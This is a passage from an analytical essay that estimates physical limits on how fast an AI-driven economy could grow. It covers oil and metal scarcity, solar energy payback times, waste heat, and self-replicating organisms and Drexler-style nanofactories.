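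| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metals have little effect on growth because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain behind new capital, and most of the metal is iron, which is plentiful. Binder, who has a doctorate in physics, expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron about 1.5 times. Together, these increases would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year. Grilo's list of topics from an interview with Binder includes the point that raw-material scarcity isn't a hard barrier. The calculation supports this for a few doublings, but it doesn't cover an economy that has to go past Skinner's barrier,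 where costs would rise far more than twentyfold.

Oil is different because people burn most of it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that making today's buildings and machines took around 500 billion barrels. Making three more sets of the same size would take another 1,500 billion, so *The AI industrial explosion* concludes that oil would largely run out after a fourfold expansion.

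Even fourfold growth is optimistic, since it leaves no oil for anything else. The essay's appendix includes the fuel that vehicles and industries would burn during construction, which brings the total to 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for each additional set. On those figures, oil would run out when the economy was about three times its present size. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in less than two years.

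Natural gas could support an eight- to tenfold expansion, because people have used only about 16% of it. Coal would last much longer, and companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. But burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. To keep doubling, an economy would probably have to run on electricity from other sources.

Binder estimates the effect by replacing all fossil fuels in the American tables with electricity. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, and electricity demand rises by 42%. The growth rates below use projected equipment costs for 2030.

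| Source of energy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |

The figures for wind and for solar without storage are too favourable, because factories would stop whenever the wind dropped or the sun set. As Binder accepts, four hours of batteries wouldn't last through the night.

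This weakens his headline estimate of 0.59. To allow for costlier materials and energy, he doubles the equipment used in mining and drilling, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 before construction lags. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries lowers it to 0.45. If lags then have the same proportional effect, the rate falls to about 0.38, and the economy doubles every 22 months instead of 14. That is still an industrial explosion, but energy slows it much more than metals do.

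### Energy payback

Whether energy would continue to slow growth depends on how quickly a power system can produce the energy needed to build another one. A power system's embodied energy is all the energy used to make it, starting from ore and other raw materials. Dividing this by the energy the system delivers each day gives its energy payback time.

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so that it produces the energy used to make it in ten days. If all the output of such panels goes into making more panels, each panel supplies a tenth of a new one every day, and the number of panels can grow at a rate of no more than 0.1 per day. The doubling time is at least 0.693 × 10, or about seven days. Even if everything else were free, an economy that ran on these panels couldn't keep doubling any faster.

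Binder calculates a similar payback time for every industry, which is how long the industry must run to produce as much of its own product as went into its equipment, directly or through suppliers. The calculation assumes 2017 production methods, but with robots in place of workers and without the capital that only people need.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback in a solar economy |
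|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Electricity has by far the longest payback time in the solar economy, at 1.57 years. This alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the needs of other industries lower the limit for the whole economy to 0.48. The same economy running on fossil fuels could grow at 1.15 a year, before allowing for construction lags. Solar power is therefore the tightest physical bottleneck with present technology, and a superintelligence would benefit greatly from a better power system.

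A power system can pay back its energy sooner if it contains less material or if each kilogram takes less energy to make. The second option has a hard limit. For any given raw material and product, thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that any process must supply, however clever it is. Chemists call it the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, and *Gibbs floor* is a convenient name for it. (It is a lower bound on energy, so it works as an upper bound on speed.)

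For aluminium, the Gibbs floor is about 29 megajoules per kilogram, and smelters use about 54 megajoules of electricity. The best iron works are also within about a factor of two of their floor, and decades of engineering have barely changed either ratio. A superintelligence could therefore at most roughly halve the energy that the best plants need for these two metals. For copper, the floor is below zero, because burning off the sulphur in the ore releases more energy than separating the metal takes. But digging up and crushing those 200 tonnes of rock still takes a lot of energy.

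Using less material offers much larger gains. Today's solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, but much of their weight is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months has little need for them to last that long.

### A power system that lasts one year

Binder therefore designs every part of a solar power system to last a year. The design uses no nanotechnology, but it assumes plenty of robot labour and decades' worth of engineering progress.

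The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use. The plastic accounts for about half the energy needed to make the panel, and much of the rest goes into aluminium oxide coatings that keep moisture out.

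At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel turns a quarter of it into electricity, and dust, heat and other losses reduce that by a fifth, to 40 watts. Making the film alone takes about 4.1 megajoules per square metre, which the panel generates in 28 hours.

Copper cables carry the power to a converter at the centre of each one-hectare field. The converter raises the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power 1,000 kilometres to the factories. For the night, the design uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, far less than lithium batteries do. But iron ore costs almost nothing, and lithium batteries need about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

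| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered (megajoules) | Share of the payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

Building the equipment to move the power takes more energy than building the equipment to capture it. Putting the factories next to the panels would cut the energy payback time to 4.3 days, while using 3,000-kilometre lines would raise it to 28 days. At 1,000 kilometres, the batteries save more energy than they take to make, because without them the lines would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium to carry the midday peak. If making each material took only its Gibbs minimum energy, the payback time at 1,000 kilometres would be 3.4 days, only about three times faster than with this design.

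The blog Reflective Disequilibrium reached a similar answer in 2020 by extrapolating past improvements in solar panels. It suggested payback times of a few months once solar power supplied much of the world's energy, and weeks or days if panels covered a large part of the planet. Such a long extrapolation is weak evidence by itself, but Binder's design gives a physical reason to think the figures are possible.

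### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every week if building factories took no energy. But smelters and plastics plants do take energy to build, and this matters more the faster the economy grows.

Building one of the cells that smelt aluminium for the power lines takes about 2.6 terajoules. The cell produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which take about 62 terajoules to make, so making about 16 days' output takes as much energy as building the cell. In an ordinary economy the energy used to build the cell is negligible, because the cell runs for years. In an economy that grows at a rate *g* per day, the average machine is only 1/*g* days old, so the energy used to build it is spread over much less output.

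Binder adds up this effect for 36 production processes, from smelting to making battery catalysts, and finds a total payback time of 10.4 + 154*g* days. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, which gives

154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, so the power system can double in 13 days. At that rate the average machine is 19 days old, and building the smelting cell adds more than 80% to the energy needed to make each tonne of aluminium.

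Delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Most of the energy goes into parts that wait only a day or two, often for the next sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy. Even if every step in the supply chain also waited up to 12 days for transport, the doubling time would be at most about a month.

The assumption about factories seems much more optimistic. Binder had Claude estimate how long each plant would take to build, and it gave two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest, whose linings crack if they warm up too quickly. The fastest large factories now take about six months to build. If every plant took eight months, its materials would wait four months on average, and the factory term in the equation would become 154*g*²e^(120*g*). The doubling time would then be about 34 days. Binder gets a similar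 figure, 32 days, by leaving out the delays and assuming factories as heavily equipped as today's. Power supply therefore need not prevent a doubling every month or so, even if the factories are fairly ordinary.

### Unproven parts and missing machines

Nobody has built this system. Small laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but the system would need a film thinner than a human hair to survive a year of rain, dust and wind. The catalyst that helps the batteries take in oxygen has worked for hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 in a year.

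Neither problem looks fatal. A simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency from about 55% to 50%. The film could fail early without slowing growth much, because if the system doubles every 16 days, less than 1% of the panels are more than four months old. A short life would matter more once growth stopped, since all the panels would then need replacing every year. At a payback time of 10.4 days, replacing them would take about 3% of the system's output, plus whatever the factories used.

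The larger gap in Binder's calculation is that it covers only power. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but finds it plausible that making robots, vehicles and chips would, because they have long supply chains and need advanced manufacturing. He doesn't calculate a limit for them. The 13-day figure is therefore a ceiling on how fast an economy could grow using this power system, not an estimate of how fast it would grow.

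An economy can grow much more slowly than the payback time of its slowest industry would allow. In the fossil-fuel version of the 2017 economy, no industry has a payback time longer than 41 days, which on its own would allow a growth rate of 9 per year. The whole economy grows at only 1.15 per year, because each industry also needs the products of all the others. Binder calculates that if energy were free and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five and a half months. The solar design could remove the worst bottleneck, but an economy that made everything else by present methods would still take months to double.

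Chips show how hard it would be to cut the economy's doubling time from months to weeks. An advanced chip takes 90 days to make. In that time, an economy that doubled every 16 days would double more than five times, so each dollar's worth of material in an unfinished chip could have become about 49 dollars' worth of something else. Even if a chip took 30 days, the factor would be almost four. Robots might get by with fewer or simpler chips, so the delay is a handicap rather than an absolute limit. Binder already had to compromise in this way on the power system, where the converters use ordinary silicon and heavier magnetic cores because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly.

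### How much room there is on Earth

People now use about 18 terawatts of power. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 333 times as much, or about 8.4 doublings. If the economy and its power use doubled every year, the panels would cover all the land in less than nine years. If they doubled every 16 days, it would take about four and a half months.

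The 6-petawatt figure is generous, since it requires Antarctica to be as sunny as a good solar site and leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. But in an economy that doubles every year, leaving half the land free would bring the limit forward by only one year. Using the oceans as well would delay it by less than two years, based on Reflective Disequilibrium's estimate that efficient panels over most of the planet could supply more than a thousand times the energy people use. Forethought's hundred trillion robots would need 10 petawatts, so panels would have to cover part of the ocean too.

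Some materials for the panels and batteries would run short much earlier. Geologists distinguish reserves, which companies could mine profitably now, from resources, which also include deposits that might become worth mining later. Dividing each material's reserves by the amount that Binder's system needs per terawatt gives the number of terawatts those reserves could support.

| Element | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from today | Ways to continue |
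|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | about 60 terawatts | 1.8 | Perovskites without caesium |
| Iodine | about 70 terawatts | 1.9 | Brines or seawater |
| Tin | about 480 terawatts | 4.7 | New deposits or another material |
| Nickel | about 540 terawatts | 4.9 | Poorer ores, nodules on the seabed |
| Copper | about 1,100 terawatts | 5.9 | Poorer ores, aluminium |
| Iron | about 3,200 terawatts | 7.5 | Poorer ores |

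Caesium is the most problematic of these, because world reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes and nobody knows how much more there is. But only the light-absorbing layers need it, and Binder thinks other recipes should be possible. Copper could also be more of a problem than he suggests. He expects it to run short only once panels cover most of the land, but the copper in known deposits would run out before they covered half. Covering all the land would take about 5.3 billion tonnes, close to all the copper that geologists think exists. These quantities are for a single set of panels, so a system that wears out every year would need almost perfect recycling once it stopped growing.

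Shortages like these would come one at a time, and each would require a new design. A superintelligence would be well suited to this work if it could test replacements as quickly as the old materials ran out.

Other energy sources would delay the limit by less than one might expect. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate when growing demand would exhaust each source. Demand growing at a yearly rate *r* reaches a limit after *k*/*r* years, where *k* is a constant for each limit, roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present energy use. They set *r* to 0.15, the rate at which AI's electricity use has grown over the past five years. The last column applies their formulas to an economy that doubles every year.

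| Limit | Years at a growth rate of 0.15 | Years with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 61 | 13 |
| Enough waste heat to boil water at the surface | 67 | 14 |
| All the deuterium in the oceans | 147 | 34 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 204 | 44 |

Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. The oceans contain enough to supply present energy use for about 25 billion years, but if energy use doubled every year, the supply would last 34 years. Errors in the estimates hardly change this, since twice as much fuel would last only one year longer.

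The middle column gives dates that are too early, because it assumes that all energy use starts growing at the AI rate immediately. AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation in which AI's energy use grows at 0.15 a year and all other energy use grows at 0.02. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface in about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in about 2200. They add that higher energy prices or more efficient computers could slow demand before then.

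### Waste heat

Burning that deuterium on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable long before the fuel ran out. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) estimates that this heat currently warms the planet by only 0.012 °C, about a hundredth of the warming from greenhouse gases.

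The power that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth absorbs about 121 petawatts of sunlight, and its surface averages about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If people release another *P* petawatts of heat and nothing else changes, the warming is roughly

Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *P*/121)^(1/4) − 1]

Six petawatts of nuclear or fusion power would warm the Earth by about 3.5 °C. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) finds that about 12 petawatts would warm it by 7 °C, and about 22 petawatts by 12 °C.

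DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people well before its surface reached 100 °C, so the 67 years is an upper bound. Energy use would reach 22 petawatts after about 47 years at Nachtrieb and Smith's growth rate, or after ten years if it doubled every year. Robots could tolerate more heat than people, so this limit depends partly on whether whoever runs the economy cares about living things.

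Nachtrieb and Smith call heat a hard limit that efficiency gains cannot bypass, which is true as long as the Earth reflects the same share of sunlight as it does now. Reflecting an extra 3–4% of incoming sunlight would offset 6 petawatts of heat, and that might be a manageable project for an economy hundreds of times larger than ours. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies the same reasoning about waste heat to other Earth-like planets, where persistent exponential growth in energy use would eventually destroy the liquid water.

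Solar power is different because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it. The planet gains heat only if the panel absorbs more sunlight than the surface it covers did. If *a* is the albedo of a surface, meaning the fraction of sunlight it reflects, the extra heat per square metre is approximately

(*a*_ground − *a*_panel) × sunlight

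Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and covers desert sand that reflects 35%. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, the planet gains 50 watts of heat per square metre of panel, more than the 40 watts of electricity that Binder's panel delivers. Over a dark forest or the sea, the gain would be close to zero or negative. Reflective Disequilibrium puts the Earth's average albedo close to that of solar panels, but says that panels over ice and snow would warm the planet unless somebody made other surfaces more reflective.

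Measurements at existing solar farms suggest that panels lower albedo only slightly. *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data on 116 large farms and found an average fall of 0.016. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide* (Wei, Ziegler and colleagues, 2024) also reports a small reduction. A fall of 0.016 over all the land on Earth would add about half a petawatt of heat and warm the planet by roughly 0.3 °C. But existing farms have gaps between the rows of panels, while Binder's film would cover the ground completely. If the film lowered albedo by 0.1, the warming would be closer to 2 °C.

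Large-scale solar power could change the weather before it changes the average temperature. *Impact Of Solar Panels On Global Climate* (2015) models large solar farms that cool their own regions by turning sunlight into electricity, which then warms the cities that use it. In the model, this transfer of heat alters the circulation of the atmosphere and shifts rainfall. A government that wanted to protect farms and cities might therefore stop building solar farms perhaps two or three doublings before they covered the land. Collecting sunlight in space would avoid the problem if the factories and computers were there too. The Sun's whole output would allow about 31 doublings beyond all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

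## Machines that copy themselves faster than factories do

Some algae double in a couple of hours, using little more than sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and a few minerals. No factory doubles nearly that fast, and even Binder's solar power system would take 16 days to double. Critics who find *AI 2027* too conservative use this difference to argue that a superintelligence would abandon factories for something smaller. Their argument assumes that much faster self-replicators are physically possible, which biology proves, and that such replicators could run an economy, for which biology is much weaker evidence.

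### Why small things copy faster

If the tips of long and short robot arms move at the same speed, an arm a tenth as long makes ten times as many movements per second, because each movement covers a tenth of the distance. If each movement also adds a part that weighs a fixed fraction of the arm's weight, the shorter arm builds its own weight in a tenth of the time. By this rule, if a metre-long arm takes a month to build its own weight, a millimetre-long arm takes about 43 minutes.

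Transport is also easier over short distances. Molecules in water drift at random, and the time they take to cover a distance rises with the square of that distance. A sugar molecule crosses a bacterium, which is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, in roughly a millisecond. It takes most of a day to drift a centimetre and more than 20 years to drift a metre. So a bacterium can manage without the heart and blood vessels that a rat needs. It also has far more surface per gram than a rat, so food enters and waste leaves quickly.

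Small size is a disadvantage when a process needs heat. A furnace stores heat in its volume but loses it through its surface, so a furnace with every dimension a tenth as large cools at least ten times as fast. This is one reason companies build large smelters. Cells avoid the problem because their chemistry works at ordinary temperatures, but a tiny replicator that needed steel would have to make it at low temperatures or get it from elsewhere.

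### What living things show

| Organism | Typical length | Doubling time in good conditions | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | a few thousandths of a millimetre | about 2 hours | Sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| Fruit flies | 3 millimetres | about 1 day | Yeast and rotting fruit |
| Rats | 20 centimetres | about 6 weeks | Grain and other food |

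The figure for flies comes from a simple calculation by Forethought. At 29 °C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, one pair could become 202 flies in eight days, which is nearly seven doublings.

Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so they resemble a workshop that buys all its materials. A population of flies can't keep doubling daily unless its food supply does too. Algae are the better comparison for a self-sufficient economy because they start from raw materials.

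Forethought bases its estimate on animals because it thinks bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines. Flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rats are a more cautious example. Forethought concludes that days or weeks would be a reasonable upper bound on how fast robot populations could double. Its *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an interview with Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, also covers the case for weekly doubling.

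One reader objected that Forethought should have called this a lower bound on the possible speed, since nobody would treat the cheetah as a limit on how fast a robot can run. The reader is right that an animal can't show that a higher speed is impossible. But Forethought asked about machines that can rebuild an industry, which no animal can do. The fact that fruit fly populations can double in a day doesn't prove that anything able to make a lathe could double that fast.

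If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that engineering can go beyond biology. Evolution can't easily redesign anything because it works by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. In giraffes, for example, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the whole neck and back up. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, which weak forces hold in shape. Engineers have neither restriction, and their aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as birds at more than ten times the speed.

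This is good evidence that machines can be stronger and faster than animals, but weaker evidence about copying, because aircraft, unlike birds, can't make more of themselves. Natural selection also strongly favours microbes that divide sooner, whereas a bird would gain little from an airliner's strength. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, add about 20 amino acids a second in bacteria. The proteins in one ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, so another ribosome needs at least six minutes to make them. The fastest bacteria double in about ten minutes when given rich food, which is close to that limit. To do much better, a designer would need something other than ribosomes.

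### What a useful replicator must do

A fast replicator would matter to an economy only if it could do most of what factories do:

1. It must make varied products, including things it doesn't need for itself, such as motors and cables.
2. It must take instructions, so that its owner can decide what it makes and when it stops copying.
3. It must supply power in a form that other machines can use, and carry that power to them.
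4. It must build large structures that keep their shape, such as bridges and turbines.

Algae partly meet the first two conditions. A ribosome can make almost any protein from a genetic sequence, and proteins can make other materials, such as bone and wood. Genetic engineers can therefore give algae instructions, though only by changing their genes. Algae fail the other two conditions. Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or send energy over long distances, and concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy.

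In the *AI 2027* version, other organisms eat the algae and turn them into useful materials for factories. That would avoid part of Binder's objection, since the algae would supply only the raw material. But the economy would grow only as fast as the slowest step in production. If the factories that turned algae into turbines doubled every six months, algae that doubled every two hours would soon exceed what the factories could use.

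It is difficult to give a fly instructions. Forethought notes that a computer can run any program written in its own code, but a fly's brain has no such code. Researchers have made some progress with simpler commands. The Rayshubskiy lab at Harvard's Rowland Institute steered live fruit flies by exploiting the reflexes the insects use to navigate (“fly microbots” paper, *PNAS*, 2025). The researchers hope to replace the cameras and projectors outside the fly with a tiny backpack that sends the signals. Even then, steering a fly is very different from teaching it to assemble a gearbox, and someone would have to manufacture the backpacks.

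### Organisms that build larger machines

Another reader of Forethought's note proposed a way to combine the fast reproduction of small animals with the strength of large ones. Engineered creatures the size of fruit flies would multiply, doubling their total weight every one to three days. They would then merge into large "biorobots" through a process like the one that turns a caterpillar into a butterfly. The biorobots wouldn't need to be clever, because AI systems would control them remotely. They would build ordinary mines and factories without depending on a worldwide supply chain for robot parts.

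Davidson had three doubts. Metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal, and he knew of no case where it joins millions together. Larger and more sophisticated organisms usually reproduce more slowly, which suggests the constraint is hard to avoid. He was also unsure how the creatures would adapt their work to changing needs. Another participant shared these doubts and added that millions of merging animals might produce too much waste heat. Someone replied by suggesting that the creatures have microwave antennae, so that a central AI could control each one.

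The merging is a little less far-fetched than Davidson's question implies. When food runs out, up to 100,000 single-celled slime moulds can gather into a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls away and grows a stalk. But that slug is far smaller and weaker than a body that can lift steel beams.

If the proposal worked, it could supply workers very quickly. A kilogram of creatures that doubled every two days would grow to 50 million tonnes in about ten weeks, enough for a billion biorobots weighing 50 kilograms each. If they needed two kilograms of feed for each kilogram of growth, they would eat about 100 million tonnes, a few per cent of the world's annual grain harvest.

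Using fast-copying organisms as workers would help greatly in the first years of the transition, when robots are scarce, but would hardly change how fast the economy grew afterwards. Even if robots and computing were free, the economy in Binder's model would double less than a month sooner, because most of its capital is in other things. The organisms would have to replace the factories as well as the workers to speed up the whole economy.

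### A small set of machine shops

Machine shops easily meet the conditions that algae fail to meet. They can make parts of almost any shape, they work from computer files, and their products include generators and bridge girders. They also reproduce fairly quickly. By Binder's figures, the payback time is 19 days for machine shops and 29 days for makers of machine tools. If everything else they needed were free, their numbers could double every 13 and 20 days, respectively.

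But a machine shop also needs steel, electricity, motors, bearings, chips and hard tips for its cutting tools. It can multiply for a while at close to its own speed if it can buy these from an existing economy. If it has to make them, it must include a steel mill, a chip factory and their suppliers, and it soon becomes the industrial economy whose doubling time Binder measured in months.

A superintelligence might design a much simpler set of machines that used fewer materials. It could also make them smaller. By the robot-arm rule, a workshop a tenth as long would copy itself ten times as fast, but its parts would need tolerances a tenth as large and its furnaces would lose heat faster. The shipping-container version of the critics' argument therefore depends on how few kinds of parts a complete set of machines would need, which we can't work out from biological doubling times.

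### Factories made of molecules

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects molecule by molecule, without furnaces or cutting tools. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in 1986 and worked it out in *Nanosystems* (1992). His machines would hold reactive molecules and press them against a growing object at exactly the right place so that they bonded to it, a process chemists call mechanosynthesis.

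*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a factory that Drexler designed. It weighs about a kilogram and takes in a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting devices pick out the right ones, and rows of tiny mills join them into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Arms of increasing size then assemble these into larger blocks, across ten stages in all. The factory makes a one-kilogram object in about an hour, so it could copy itself in about the same time if it could make all its own parts.

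The speed comes from taking the robot-arm rule to its extreme. A mill of 250,000 atoms that placed a million atoms a second would handle its own weight in a quarter of a second. At that rate, less than a tenth of a gram of mills could make a kilogram an hour. If the mills ran a thousand times more slowly, 70 grams of them would be enough, so they could fall far short of their top speed and still meet the hourly figure, provided they work at all.

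The larger stages would not take up much more room either. Suppose each machine joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide. A machine half as wide works twice as fast, so four of them can supply one larger machine. Together, the four have half the larger machine's volume, and the sixteen that supply them have a quarter. However many stages there are, the smaller machines together take up less space than the largest.

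Drexler told the charity evaluator GiveWell, in an interview for its *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, that the concept of these factories doesn't include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. Mature factories would use common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Those elements could still be enough for an economy if strong forms of carbon replaced most metals.

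### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known critic of this idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about it.

Smalley had written that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers. They bring whole molecules together, as enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) do, and the atoms inside stay attached to their neighbours. Drexler won this point, because Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry.

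Smalley then argued that enzymes work only in water, where they can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. He also asked where a machine would get its enzymes and how it would notice a damaged one. His claim about water is too strong. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, gives examples of enzymes that work at unusually high temperatures and pressures. It adds that the proteins that release oxygen in photosynthesis don't work in a watery environment, though none of these enzymes makes steel.

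Drexler's main answer was that his factories contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would do the job that water does in a cell, bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart. Groups of atoms next to the tool's reactive part could imitate the helpful effects of a liquid. For well-chosen molecules, he expected a million reliable steps a second. Computers and spare parts would handle damage and mistakes.

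Smalley didn't accept this. He thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move along a particular path at the same time. Guiding them would take something very like an enzyme, which needs a liquid. Drexler had suggested choosing other reactions when one failed, but Smalley suspected that the reactions that worked would make "a very, very short list".

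The dispute is over whether that list is long enough. Drexler needs only enough reliable reactions to make a factory's own parts and some useful products, not all of chemistry. Neither Smalley's arguments nor Drexler's calculations settled the question. Smalley also treated the lack of a working plan as a silent concession by Drexler, which doesn't follow.

### Heat and mistakes

The physicist Richard Jones objects in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters* that Drexler applies the principles of mechanical engineering to chemistry, although very small objects behave differently from large ones. Heat shakes them constantly, and their surfaces tend to stick together. Jones acknowledges that Drexler knows this and that Drexler's views are far more sophisticated than the popular pictures of miniature submarines.

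Drexler's answer is to make the parts stiff and the unwanted reactions difficult. In Nanowerk (2013), he calls for energy barriers typically more than 50 times the energy of thermal shaking. A single jolt has about an e^(−50) chance, or 2 in 10²², of crossing a barrier 50 times that energy. An atom that vibrates ten trillion times a second would cross it about once in 16 years. The physics therefore allows very reliable machines, if real tools can provide barriers that high.

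These machines would need to be very reliable. Drexler's error rate is one in a trillion operations. A diamond block a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 180 billion atoms, so if each atom took one operation, about one block in six would contain a mistake. The factory could discard those blocks or tolerate a few misplaced atoms. At one mistake in a billion operations, roughly the rate cells achieve when they copy DNA with proofreading, each block would contain around 180 mistakes. The design would then work only if its parts could tolerate many more faults.

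### From the 2006 review to later experiments

The National Research Council's committee found Drexler's ideas hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. His arguments use accepted science, but the tools needed to build his structures didn't exist, and showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. The committee compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's calculations about rockets. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended funding experiments.

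The committee's verdict was "unknown", although both sides could find support in it. The committee saw no fundamental barrier to patterning matter at the atomic scale. In 2000 researchers used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and in 2004 others placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee calculated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, factories would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. But it described a vast gap between these slow experiments and mass production.

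Researchers have since gone further. In 2012 physicists in Sydney made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom positioned in a similar way. In 2017 chemists in Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that carries another molecule between two reaction sites, and they could program it to make any of four products. The Manchester molecule is closer to what Drexler proposed, although it works in a liquid. Neither device can make parts for a copy of itself.

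Freitas and Merkle also tried to develop Drexler's approach directly through the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and aimed to build diamond-like structures by mechanosynthesis. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review of this work, warns that the unfamiliar physics at such small scales may be insurmountable in practice. A superintelligence would presumably get further than a few small teams, but we can't tell from their record how much further.

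### Power for very small machines

Drexler's factory copies itself in an hour only if something else supplies its power and refined ingredients. *If Anyone Builds It* describes replicators that also double every hour but could live on sunlight and air. We can check this claim with the kind of energy calculation Binder used for solar panels.

Turning carbon dioxide into a kilogram of solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules, however clever the machine. Suppose a replicator gets 40 watts from each square metre, as Binder's panel does on average. If it has a mass of *m* kilograms for each square metre of sunlight that it catches, its doubling time in seconds is at least

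0.693 × 33,000,000 × *m*/40

| Mass per square metre of sunlight | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1 gram | 10 minutes |
| 10 grams | 1.6 hours |
| 100 grams | 16 hours |
| 1 kilogram | 6.6 days |
| 10 kilograms | 2 months |

So hourly doubling on sunlight is possible in principle, but only for a layer that weighs about six grams per square metre. A diamond layer of that weight would be less than two thousandths of a millimetre thick. *If Anyone Builds It* also cites a calculation by Freitas that such machines could black out the sky in less than three days. The energy figures don't rule that out, because a haze of tiny machines could be this light. The haze would be a devastating weapon, but it would contain far less material per square metre than a power station or a bridge.

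The same limit applies to Drexler's desktop factory. To make a kilogram of carbon products an hour from carbon dioxide, it would need at least 9.2 kilowatts, the output of about 230 square metres of solar panels. At 100 grams per square metre, the panels would weigh 23 kilograms. A self-sufficient factory would have to copy its panels as well as itself, making 24 kilograms of equipment, which would take a day instead of an hour.

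Binder uses similar reasoning to argue that nanotechnology would still face the physical limits of building a power grid. The chemical bonds in a battery limit how much energy it can store and also determine how much energy it takes to make the battery. Very small machines would also need conductors to send power across a country, and the usual physics would apply to those conductors. Binder concludes that a nanotechnological economy that stores power overnight and sends it long distances would still take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, the thickness of the panels would limit its growth, and he can't rule out an energy supply that doubles in several days.

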